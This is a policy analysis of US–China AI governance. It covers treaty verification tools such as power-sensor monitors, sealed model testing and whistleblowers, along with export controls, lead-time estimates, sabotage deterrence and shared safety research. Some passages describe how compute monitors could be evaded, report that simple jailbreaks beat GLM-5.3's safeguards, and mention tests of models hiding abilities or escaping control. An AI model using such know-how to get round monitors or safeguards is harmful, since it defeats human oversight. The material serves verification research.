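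### Instruments that check the work

Instruments could show what chips are doing without an inspector present. Security features inside a chip could log the programs it runs, a network tap could record data passing between chips, and a sensor could measure the chips' power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that features inside the chip offer the clearest view. They are also the hardest to trust, because a country can't easily confirm that a chip from its rival's suppliers has no hidden functions.

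External devices avoid some of these problems. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest that the two sides could jointly make simple devices in older chip factories and attach them to existing hardware. They estimate that designing and installing the devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take years to spread.

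A recent experiment shows that power sensors are promising but still need much more development. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current drawn by a graphics processor (GPU), the usual type of AI chip, for 23.4 hours. A program learned the pattern of the permitted work, inference and idling, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

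The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre that monitored 100,000 chips separately would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine signals or ignore brief alarms. The method also depends on a reference recording, and if that recording is corrupted, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving any sign of trouble.

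Other projects check the computation itself. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two of them. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that would record network traffic and repeat computations to see whether the results match. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. The design would not need a processor that both governments trust, but it does not cover computing that a country has hidden.

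All of this is far from a working treaty system. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the builders as a small group of engineers, and a rack is a tiny fraction of a frontier data centre. The Oxford estimate of several months now looks optimistic, although no government has yet made the focused effort it assumed.

The choice of rule affects how good the instruments must be. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares an inference-only rule, under which monitored chips may only run approved models, with a rule that allows training up to a limit. The second is probably harder to check, because inspectors must measure training as well as detect it. But the first would stop even harmless training on those chips, and companies would resist it more. Lui therefore argues against devoting most verification research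 to the inference-only rule.

### Company accounts

Companies could begin by reporting how they use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports, checked by outside auditors, that list AI research, safety research and service to customers separately. A slowdown could then mean a smaller share of computing power for AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which the share a company uses to improve capabilities falls from 66% to 20%.

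Dean and Larsen do not think a basic report could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total computing, a firm with a million chips could still misreport 60,000 of them, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 48 days. Such audits could show that a company had greatly reduced its research, but they could not rule out one large forbidden run.

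### Testing a model without handing it over

A promise to test models before release raises a different problem. China would not give American testers the weights of its best model, and the Americans would not want to reveal their most sensitive tests, such as those for help with biological weapons. Harack and colleagues outline a way to keep both secret:

1. A trusted device at the developer's data centre computes a short code from the model. Any change to the model would change the code, but nobody can work out the model from it.
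2. The developer sends the encrypted model to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. The neutral centre confirms that the model matches the code, runs the other country's tests and releases only the results.

Nobody has built such a centre, and it would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Some leading chips already have security features that could support parts of the scheme, but Harack and colleagues want more research on whether these would withstand a very sophisticated attack. Interest is growing, and more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed sealed testing and related methods at a meeting in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

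Sealed testing can prove that the other side tested a particular model, but not that the tests were good enough or that the results show the model's full abilities. Each country would also have to confirm that the other's tests did not secretly copy the model.

Checking how people use a model after release is harder still. Inspectors would need records of what users asked, which contain private conversations and business secrets. They might be able to check a service with millions of users by taking encrypted samples. But a team of hackers or soldiers needs only a few chips, and most of the methods in the RAND study can't reliably detect use on that scale.

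### People who know

A secret project also needs staff, and some of them may disclose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three of its six layers of verification. Governments could use these three first because they need little new technology. Intelligence agencies already watch their rivals without their consent. Interviews reveal more to the rival, because a researcher who explains what they are working on may also explain how it works.

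Nobody knows how well these methods would work. If each person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 300 people would have about a 95% chance of being exposed within a year, and one with 50 people about a 40% chance. Such estimates can be misleading because a state can choose and watch the people it employs, as the Soviet Union did in its secret biological weapons programme.

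Whistleblowing would probably also expose American violations more readily than Chinese ones. An American engineer can go to a journalist or a court, while a Chinese engineer who reported a state project would risk far more. Beijing might therefore see a treaty that relied on whistleblowers as safer for itself, and Washington might reject it.

### A treaty built on these methods

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Their draft agreement shows how these measures might be combined. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access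 to the chips. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and it could last for decades.

Even under the strict 16-chip rule, 16 chips running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each could pass the monitoring threshold in about 18 days without an inspector nearby. They would need about five years to reach the level that is banned outright, so one small cluster poses little danger under present methods. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, which the same cluster would reach in six months.

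The limits would keep training well below the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 model from January 2025 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues defend such a low limit by arguing that nobody can predict how much computing will produce a dangerous system. They also want to stop before one exists, because afterwards inspectors would have to control every chip that could run it.

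Critics can object that tracking chips and researchers would give governments new powers to abuse. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think a race is riskier, since the winner might gain power that nobody could challenge. This reply persuades only someone who already expects superintelligence to arrive soon and to confer that much power. Scher and colleagues also concede that neither government is worried enough to agree, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

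An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would not be enough for long either. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country or company would catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would have to control exports to outsiders, impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt dangerous projects by other means. Its members can learn from verification when to act, but they would still have to agree on what to do.

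### What could defeat the checks

Better algorithms are the most serious long-term threat because they can arrive suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result about sevenfold. Another such invention could make a limit obsolete. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which inspectors could review the training code used on the largest clusters for unfamiliar techniques. A cheat might develop a new method in secret but would want to use it on those clusters. The review would expose some of a company's most valuable secrets, and it would not help if the new method needed only a small cluster.

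Scher and colleagues would also interview the people capable of such research, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands. That estimate may become outdated because AI systems now do a growing share of research themselves. An interviewer can question an engineer about a secret project, but if an AI system ran the experiments, its owner might more easily hide or delete it.

A side could also cheat by spreading a training run across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that this would not necessarily defeat a treaty. A dispersed run is less efficient, so it needs more chips, and a chip registry makes it hard to acquire many extra chips unnoticed. This safeguard is weaker where many older chips are unregistered, because newer training methods can combine different types of hardware.

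Open-weight models escape most of these controls because people can run them on fewer chips than any treaty would cover. But a promise not to publish model weights is unusually easy to check, because others can see when weights are published. A country that wanted to limit the spread of dangerous abilities could start with that promise, without restricting training. The promise would not protect against theft, and it would be harder on Chinese companies, whose business depends more on open weights.

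Secret military projects are harder to check. Neither army would let foreign inspectors watch its computers, and exempting military data centres would defeat the purpose of the treaty. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI facilities away from other sensitive sites, so that inspections expose fewer unrelated secrets. They also want researchers to study the option of building data centres in containers, which both sides could inspect and seal before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. The army would have to trust that the monitoring equipment did not reveal the containers' location.

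Even a military project needs chips, power and skilled people, and every verification method that works on one of these makes cheating slower and more expensive. A government that demanded certainty would still refuse to sign. Panda thinks good verification should help reduce that kind of worst-case planning, and notes that politics was a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology.

Joint work on the instruments could make them easier to accept. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Panda proposes an exchange between verification experts for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also calls for research on methods that both countries could trust. The two countries could start by testing the instruments on a rack of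 ordinary chips that holds no secrets, and let engineers from each side try to fool the instruments.

### What each side could check, and when

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. The evidence from 2026 supports a more detailed timetable:

| Commitment | How a rival could check it | When |
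|---|---|---|
| Build no undeclared data centre above about 10 MW | Satellites and intelligence | Now, unless the owner hides it well |
| Keep known data centres switched off | Resident inspectors | Now |
| Publish no weights of the most capable models | Public releases | Now |
| Keep new chips at declared sites | Registry and location checks | Partly within about a year |
| Only run approved models at declared sites | Sensors, network taps and repeated computation | Perhaps within a few years |
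| Keep declared training runs below a limit | The same tools and code review | Perhaps within a few years, but harder |
| Test each declared model before release | Sealed tests in a neutral data centre | Perhaps within a few years |
| Do no training at small hidden sites | Whistleblowers and intelligence | No reliable method |
| Do no research on better algorithms | Interviews and code review | No reliable method |
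| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Access to weapons and command systems | No known method that armies would accept |

The entries for the next few years assume that governments will soon pay for large trials. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that others can verify and audit. That is a reasonable hope for declared data centres, but for hidden ones it depends on how fast the amount of computing needed for AI development falls.

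The last row covers the pledge that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of effort, states could verify rules about AI in weapons only to a limited degree. A drone's software determines whether it waits for an operator's approval or chooses its own target, and its owner can change that software after the inspectors leave. A log might show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer had time to consider the decision.

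## Does keeping a lead over China make safety easier or harder?

Neither government can yet verify most promises about AI, so some Americans would rather rely on staying ahead than on an agreement. On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, AsiaOne reported.

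The fuller argument that a lead makes safety easier has three parts. First, a country six months ahead can spend two months testing a model and still be first, while a country one week ahead can't. Second, the leading country can bargain with others. Amodei proposed in late 2024 that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, delay its adversaries' access to them, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology who opposes the idea, quotes the proposal in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme in which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology in return for promises to use it peacefully. He expected adversaries would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Third, a company can withhold a dangerous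 ability only while nobody else offers it.

### What one head start achieved

The best test of this argument so far comes from cybersecurity. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

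So the lead gave developers five months to repair software without racing attackers, but that was not enough. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A head start protects people only if developers repair the software and users install the repairs before the follower catches up.

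### How long is the lead?

Most estimates of the lead compare the best closed models, which are American, with the best open-weight models, which are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

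Even 64 days overstates how far behind Moonshot was. Willison noted that the company began selling access to the model on 23 October, only 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Both companies must have finished their models some time before selling them, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

The gap in cybersecurity looks longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two estimates cover different models as well as different skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro had not yet come out, and Moonshot deliberately limited its cyber abilities, so a low cyber score for that model would partly reflect Moonshot's caution.

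Other measurements are both higher and lower than these figures. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months for early 2026, while its *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

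China may not be further behind in cybersecurity than in AI overall. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and found that its overall ability was similar to that of an American model from December 2025, and its cyber ability to that of one from February 2026. On these tests, the cyber gap was about two months shorter than the overall gap.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post based on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so private tests are probably the better guide. Once every good model scores near the maximum on a test, it can no longer show who is ahead. The research firm SemiAnalysis adjusts for differences in difficulty by scaling scores to the best result of each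 era. By that measure, China's DeepSeek V3 had almost caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, but the American lead has since grown again.

### Who can spend it?

Suppose the United States is 93 days ahead and American companies wait 90 days, the longer of the waits Amodei suggested, before using a new model to develop the next one. If Chinese companies keep their pace, the lead shrinks to three days. With a lead of six and a half months, or about 195 days, the American companies could wait twice and still be about 15 days ahead.

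This is probably too pessimistic, because a wait would also slow Chinese companies that rely on distillation. If they slowed to half their usual pace, a 90-day wait would shorten the lead by only 45 days.

The bigger difficulty is that the lead belongs to a country, but companies make most of the decisions. If the United States is three months ahead of China but OpenAI is three weeks behind Anthropic, Anthropic can't take three months for safety work. American companies may use the lead to race each other unless a law or an agreement binds them all.

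A long lead can also make an agreement harder to reach. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard may keep racing while the frontrunner pauses if the gap between them is wide.

### How chip controls work

The United States tries to keep its lead mainly by limiting China's access to AI chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. This seven-to-one advantage has produced a lead of only a few months, partly because copying takes fewer resources than inventing, American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and Chinese companies rent some of the chips that went to other countries.

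In October 2022 Washington began limiting the performance of the chips that companies could sell to China and how fast those chips could exchange data. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips. Manufacturers could also get round the limit on data exchange by understating a chip's speed or making it adjustable. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres, an older and less efficient generation.

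The limits on sales have changed several times since. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them, but the US government banned its sale to China in April 2025. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200, which Bessent described in November 2026 as still the best chip China could buy under licence. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had warned against these sales. It calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest.

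Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". The companies may also have preferred to rent newer chips abroad.

The US government held for nearly twenty years that selling cloud computing power was not an export, according to the legal site Mondaq. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such access "a path of least resistance" for companies under restrictions. In July 2026 Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had gone further, acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Chinese companies may not buy, and using GB300s in Thailand, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded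 to requests for comment.

### The November rule

On 19 November the Commerce Department closed much of this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The requirement also applies to a data centre that changes its use after the chips arrive.

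The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in the last section, 760 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips to run experiments or serve some customers, but not enough to train a frontier model. They also can't avoid the limit by combining many small sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they work as a single network.

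Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That delay could widen the lead considerably. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights came out. If no other Chinese company did better, the lag would grow to about eight months before a successor arrived on the usual schedule, or about 14 months if it took a year. Z.ai or DeepSeek would probably fill part of that gap,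 unless the rule hurt them as much.

China can't soon replace the lost chips with its own. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. But Nvidia will go from getting nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei to getting about nine times as much. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Nvidia's chips will supply about 100 times as much total computing power as Huawei's in 2028, down from about 200 times in 2026.

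A small share of the world's AI chip output can still be enough for one dangerous project. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. If they worked together as efficiently as Nvidia's, they could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 36 days. Chip controls can limit how many models China trains and how many people use them, but they no longer keep it from training a large one. They also can't restrict access to models whose weights are already public, such as GLM-5.3.

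### The case against controls

Triolo argues in The Cairo Review in mid-2025 that export controls make everyone less safe. He thinks that safeguards cannot work worldwide without China, and that American policy has kept China from joining them. He recalls that Amodei himself warned in 2017 of a US–China race that could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo also objects that Washington denies China technology with great civilian benefits, such as better health care, because of a military advantage that remains speculative.

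His prediction about diplomacy was too gloomy. The two governments resumed AI talks in 2026 while the controls were in force, and the November rule did not stop the Shenzhen summit. But the talks have not reached anything that would require much trust, and controls may be one reason. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reported rising tension over the accusations against Moonshot in July. After Shenzhen, analysts interviewed by the broadcaster CNA still listed the new chip limits among the threats to the détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

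The Commerce Department's export control bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (BIS, 2026). Bessent therefore runs both the AI safety dialogue and a department that helped write the latest limits on Chinese AI. When his officials ask how a Chinese laboratory tests its models, their Chinese counterparts may reasonably wonder whether the Americans will use the answers to decide what to restrict next.

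Triolo's second claim is that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. He says evenoted former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt now basically admits that they have accelerated Chinese progress. The weak demand for H200s fits this claim, since companies that expected to depend on American chips for years would probably have bought more. However, Epoch AI's figures show that self-reliance remains distant. Both sides can be right if controls hold China back in the 2020s but leave Washington with less influence over it in the 2030s. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years would accept that trade-off, but someone who expects a long contest might not.

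In July 2026, China was also considering tighter export controls on its own AI and chip technology (Yang, 2026, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*). If each country keeps its best technology from the other, they will have fewer shared systems to test, and each will know less about what the other can do.

Triolo wants the whole industry to move towards open weights, because he thinks secrecy breeds fear. Each government would then learn more about the other's models. The serious weakness is that defenders would lose the head start that let them repair software before GLM-5.3 came out.

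### Trading chips for promises

Triolo suggests that Washington ease some controls, such as those on hardware for running models, to build confidence for talks about AGI. Sheehan opposes such trades because he expects the resulting safety work to be half-hearted.

The United States would also have to deliver its side of the bargain at once, while China would deliver its side over several years, and Washington couldn't take back the chips if Beijing broke its word. Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, so permission to buy more is not worth much to Beijing.

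Rented computing would be easier to trade for safety commitments. An American-approved data centre in Malaysia could cut off a Chinese customer within hours, and Washington could renew a licence only while the customer kept its side of the deal, for example by testing its models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. Sheehan's objection would still apply, since a company can run a required test carelessly. Beijing might also refuse to let its companies depend on computing that a rival can switch off.

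### Deterrence by sabotage

Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their proposal relies on neither winning the race nor agreeing to stop it. They argue that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence first. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might die. Either possibility would give other states reason to sabotage the project.

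Rivals would also have the means to stop a bid for dominance. A state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. If every government knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none should try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the great powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid attacking by mistake.

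The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation threatens to destroy the attacker, but sabotage may cost a racing state only a training run. Suppose a successful bid is worth V and a sabotaged one costs L. If q is the chance that sabotage works, a bid has negative value only when

(1 − q)V < qL, or q > V / (V + L).

If the racing state gains 10 from a successful bid (V) and loses 1 from a sabotaged one (L), sabotage must succeed more than 91% of the time to deter the bid. If sabotage leads to a war in which the racing state loses 40, a 20% chance of success is enough. Mild sabotage therefore deters only if it is almost certain to work. Violent sabotage deters more easily, but a government would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, and its rival might count on that hesitation.

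It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, and experts can't agree whether China is three months behind or ten. A state that waited for proof might act too late, especially if AI was speeding up its own development inside a laboratory, but a state that acted early might attack an ordinary commercial project. The damage from sabotage may also be temporary, because the victim can restore a backup of the model or continue at a site that the attacker never found.

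Triolo considers this uncertainty the greatest danger of a race. He fears that either government might attack the other's data centres if it believed the other was close to AGI. Beijing might even move against Taiwan, the source of American companies' best chips. The threat of sabotage would also deepen the distrust that already hampers the incident channel.

Deterrence could still support an agreement by letting states punish serious violations without a world government. But it requires much of the same information as a treaty. If Washington and Beijing could see each other's projects well enough to sabotage the right one at the right moment, they could probably also verify a promise not to start it.

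## What safety work can rivals share, and through which technical bodies?

Rivals can make each other's AI safer without agreeing to slow its development, by sharing research on how to test and control it. But much of this research also makes AI more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also better at following instructions, which customers pay for. A laboratory that shares its best safety methods with a rival may therefore give away part of its lead.

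### When sharing pays

Sheehan suggests that a method would be worth sharing even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Real methods don't come with such figures, but the earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much capability a state could reasonably give away.

Suppose two equal states are racing. Each project carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both states, the winner gets everything (W = 1), and C is 2. One state gives the other a method that cuts the other's risk by a quarter, to 11.25%. The chance that neither project fails rises from 72.25% to 0.85 × 0.8875 = 75.44%. If p is the sharing state's chance of winning when nothing fails, sharing pays when

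0.7544p − 0.2456 × 2 > 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775 × 2

p > 39%.

The sharing state would still be better off if p fell from 50% to 40%. A 2% gain in the rival's capability would probably lower p by much less than that. A government that feared catastrophe less, and set C at 0.5, should not share if doing so would push p below 46%.

Sharing could also make a pause harder to keep. If W is 1, a joint pause is stable when C exceeds 1/(2r) − 1, where r is the risk from racing. If both states adopt the method, r falls from 15% to 11.25% and the threshold rises from 2.33 to 3.44. Two governments that put C at 3 would keep the pause without the method but break it with the method, because racing would be less dangerous. Nobody has agreed to a pause, so this problem is hypothetical, but it is still a reason to share tests that reveal a danger before sharing methods that only reduce it.

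In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. The links also did not make Soviet weapons more powerful. Few AI safety methods are so easy to separate from the systems they protect.

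### Which research is safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether a joint project might advance the most capable AI in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. They apply these tests to four areas of research.

| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They confirm claims about a system without improving it | Inspectors may learn about a site's security, or a partner may hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
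| Protocols and best practice | They mostly write down what both sides already know | Each country may push for rules that favour its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Common software makes results comparable | The same tools and computing power can help build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | They measure a model without improving it | Methods that bring out a model's full ability can also raise it, and some tests contain secrets |

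One paper concludes that verification and protocols are the areas of safety work best suited to cooperation between rivals. Engineers can reduce the danger of hidden flaws in verification tools by developing them in the open and paying outsiders to find bugs. Protocols are easier to agree on if they specify results and leave the methods to each country.

Evaluations are harder to share because a test is informative only if it draws out the model's full ability, and the methods for doing that can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the same instruction into some products. A rival that learned a better such trick during a joint test could use it immediately. A precise test for a dangerous ability would also let anyone trying to build that ability measure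 their progress.

Whether rivals can safely share safety work can depend as much on the topic as on the area of research. Two rivals could safely compare tests for false or biased answers, but a realistic test of an attack on the power grid might require details of how the grid works. Sealed testing in a neutral centre could eventually protect those details.

This ranking covers only the dangers of cooperation, since Bucknall and colleagues leave its benefits to later work. Writing down what both sides already know is safe partly because it adds little. Sheehan thinks one of the most valuable things the two countries could exchange is how they test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control. Those tests are evaluations, which are riskier to share. Verification may be the best compromise, because it is fairly safe to share and both governments would need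 it for any binding limit.

### Safety in parallel

Under Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", each government reduces AI risks in its own interest, so it makes the most important decisions at home. Contact between the two countries informs those decisions by spreading useful methods and showing each government what the other is doing.

Officials could use the government dialogue to share information about new threats and how to detect them, and leave less sensitive subjects to Track II dialogues between people outside government, such as scientists and former officials. If a technical exchange seemed too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead. Sheehan expects both countries to benefit, because the American lead in safety research may not last and Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power.

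The exchanges are meant to build each side's confidence that the other understands the risks, not that it has good intentions. Officials who understand a danger to their own country have a selfish reason to act on it. Suppose American officials ask how Chinese laboratories check whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. The level of detail in the answer would indicate whether anyone there has worked on the problem.

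In the earlier models, this kind of knowledge helps a government estimate its rival's C, and so how likely the rival is to race. But a government can understand a danger well and still accept it because it fears losing the race more. Sheehan treats any binding agreement as a bonus and concedes that his approach may not be enough.

### An American and a Chinese agenda

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution nine days before Sheehan's essay, proposes a similar exchange. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to discuss the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to give anything up in return for what it learned.

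Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons. Each country had its own reasons to want this, and they say the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. They would keep export controls, Chinese access to American models and restrictions on open-weight models out of the talks.

In September, Xiao Qian, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave a Chinese view in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She sorts the risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced AI, and effects on society as a whole. For malfunctions, she proposes a joint technical working group on test methods, incident reports and release practices. Effects on society, such as harm to children and lost jobs, may be the easiest subject politically.

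The two agendas overlap on testing and on misuse by non-state actors. Xiao also suggests that governments identify infrastructure that deserves special protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable attacks. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone such red lines until there was more trust. Xiao advises against new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Following that advice would make safety talks depend on trade policy, which the Brookings proposal is meant to avoid.

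Both proposals call for participants with technical expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the disappointing Geneva talks of 2024 on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. Asia Society thought that neither delegation had much technical expertise. On either account, a working group would need people whose job is testing models.

### What each capital suspects

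In Washington, the main worry is that China would use safety talks to obtain American technology. Project Glasswing, which gives defenders access to Anthropic's Mythos model, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Access would have helped Chinese engineers repair their software, but it could also have helped them attack other countries' systems or copy the model's abilities.

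The worry in Beijing is that safety is a pretext for holding China back. That worry has some basis. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, as wanting agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American AI. They warn that China would see pressure to restrict open-weight models as an attack on its ability to compete, since almost all its models are open.

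Xiao notes that Bessent has suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies while also seeking talks on shared risks. She also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own. Each side is suspicious of the other's products. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

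Both suspicions have some basis, so the two sides should begin with exchanges that would be of little use for stealing technology or restraining a competitor. Misuse by criminals and terrorists is a good first topic. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from a US–China Track II dialogue, Chan wants both countries to adopt similar limits on what models will help users do. Otherwise, people planning an attack can choose whichever country's models are less restrictive. The governments could also tell each other how known attackers have tried to misuse AI.

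Chan's second proposal needs a limit because it would include naming the individuals or groups possibly involved. Beijing may consider political opponents malicious actors, so an American official who passed on a name could endanger someone innocent. The two governments could share information about attack methods without identifying anyone. In the same collection, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian recommends starting with small, separate measures, which let each side test the other's conduct without much exposure.

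### The network of AI safety institutes

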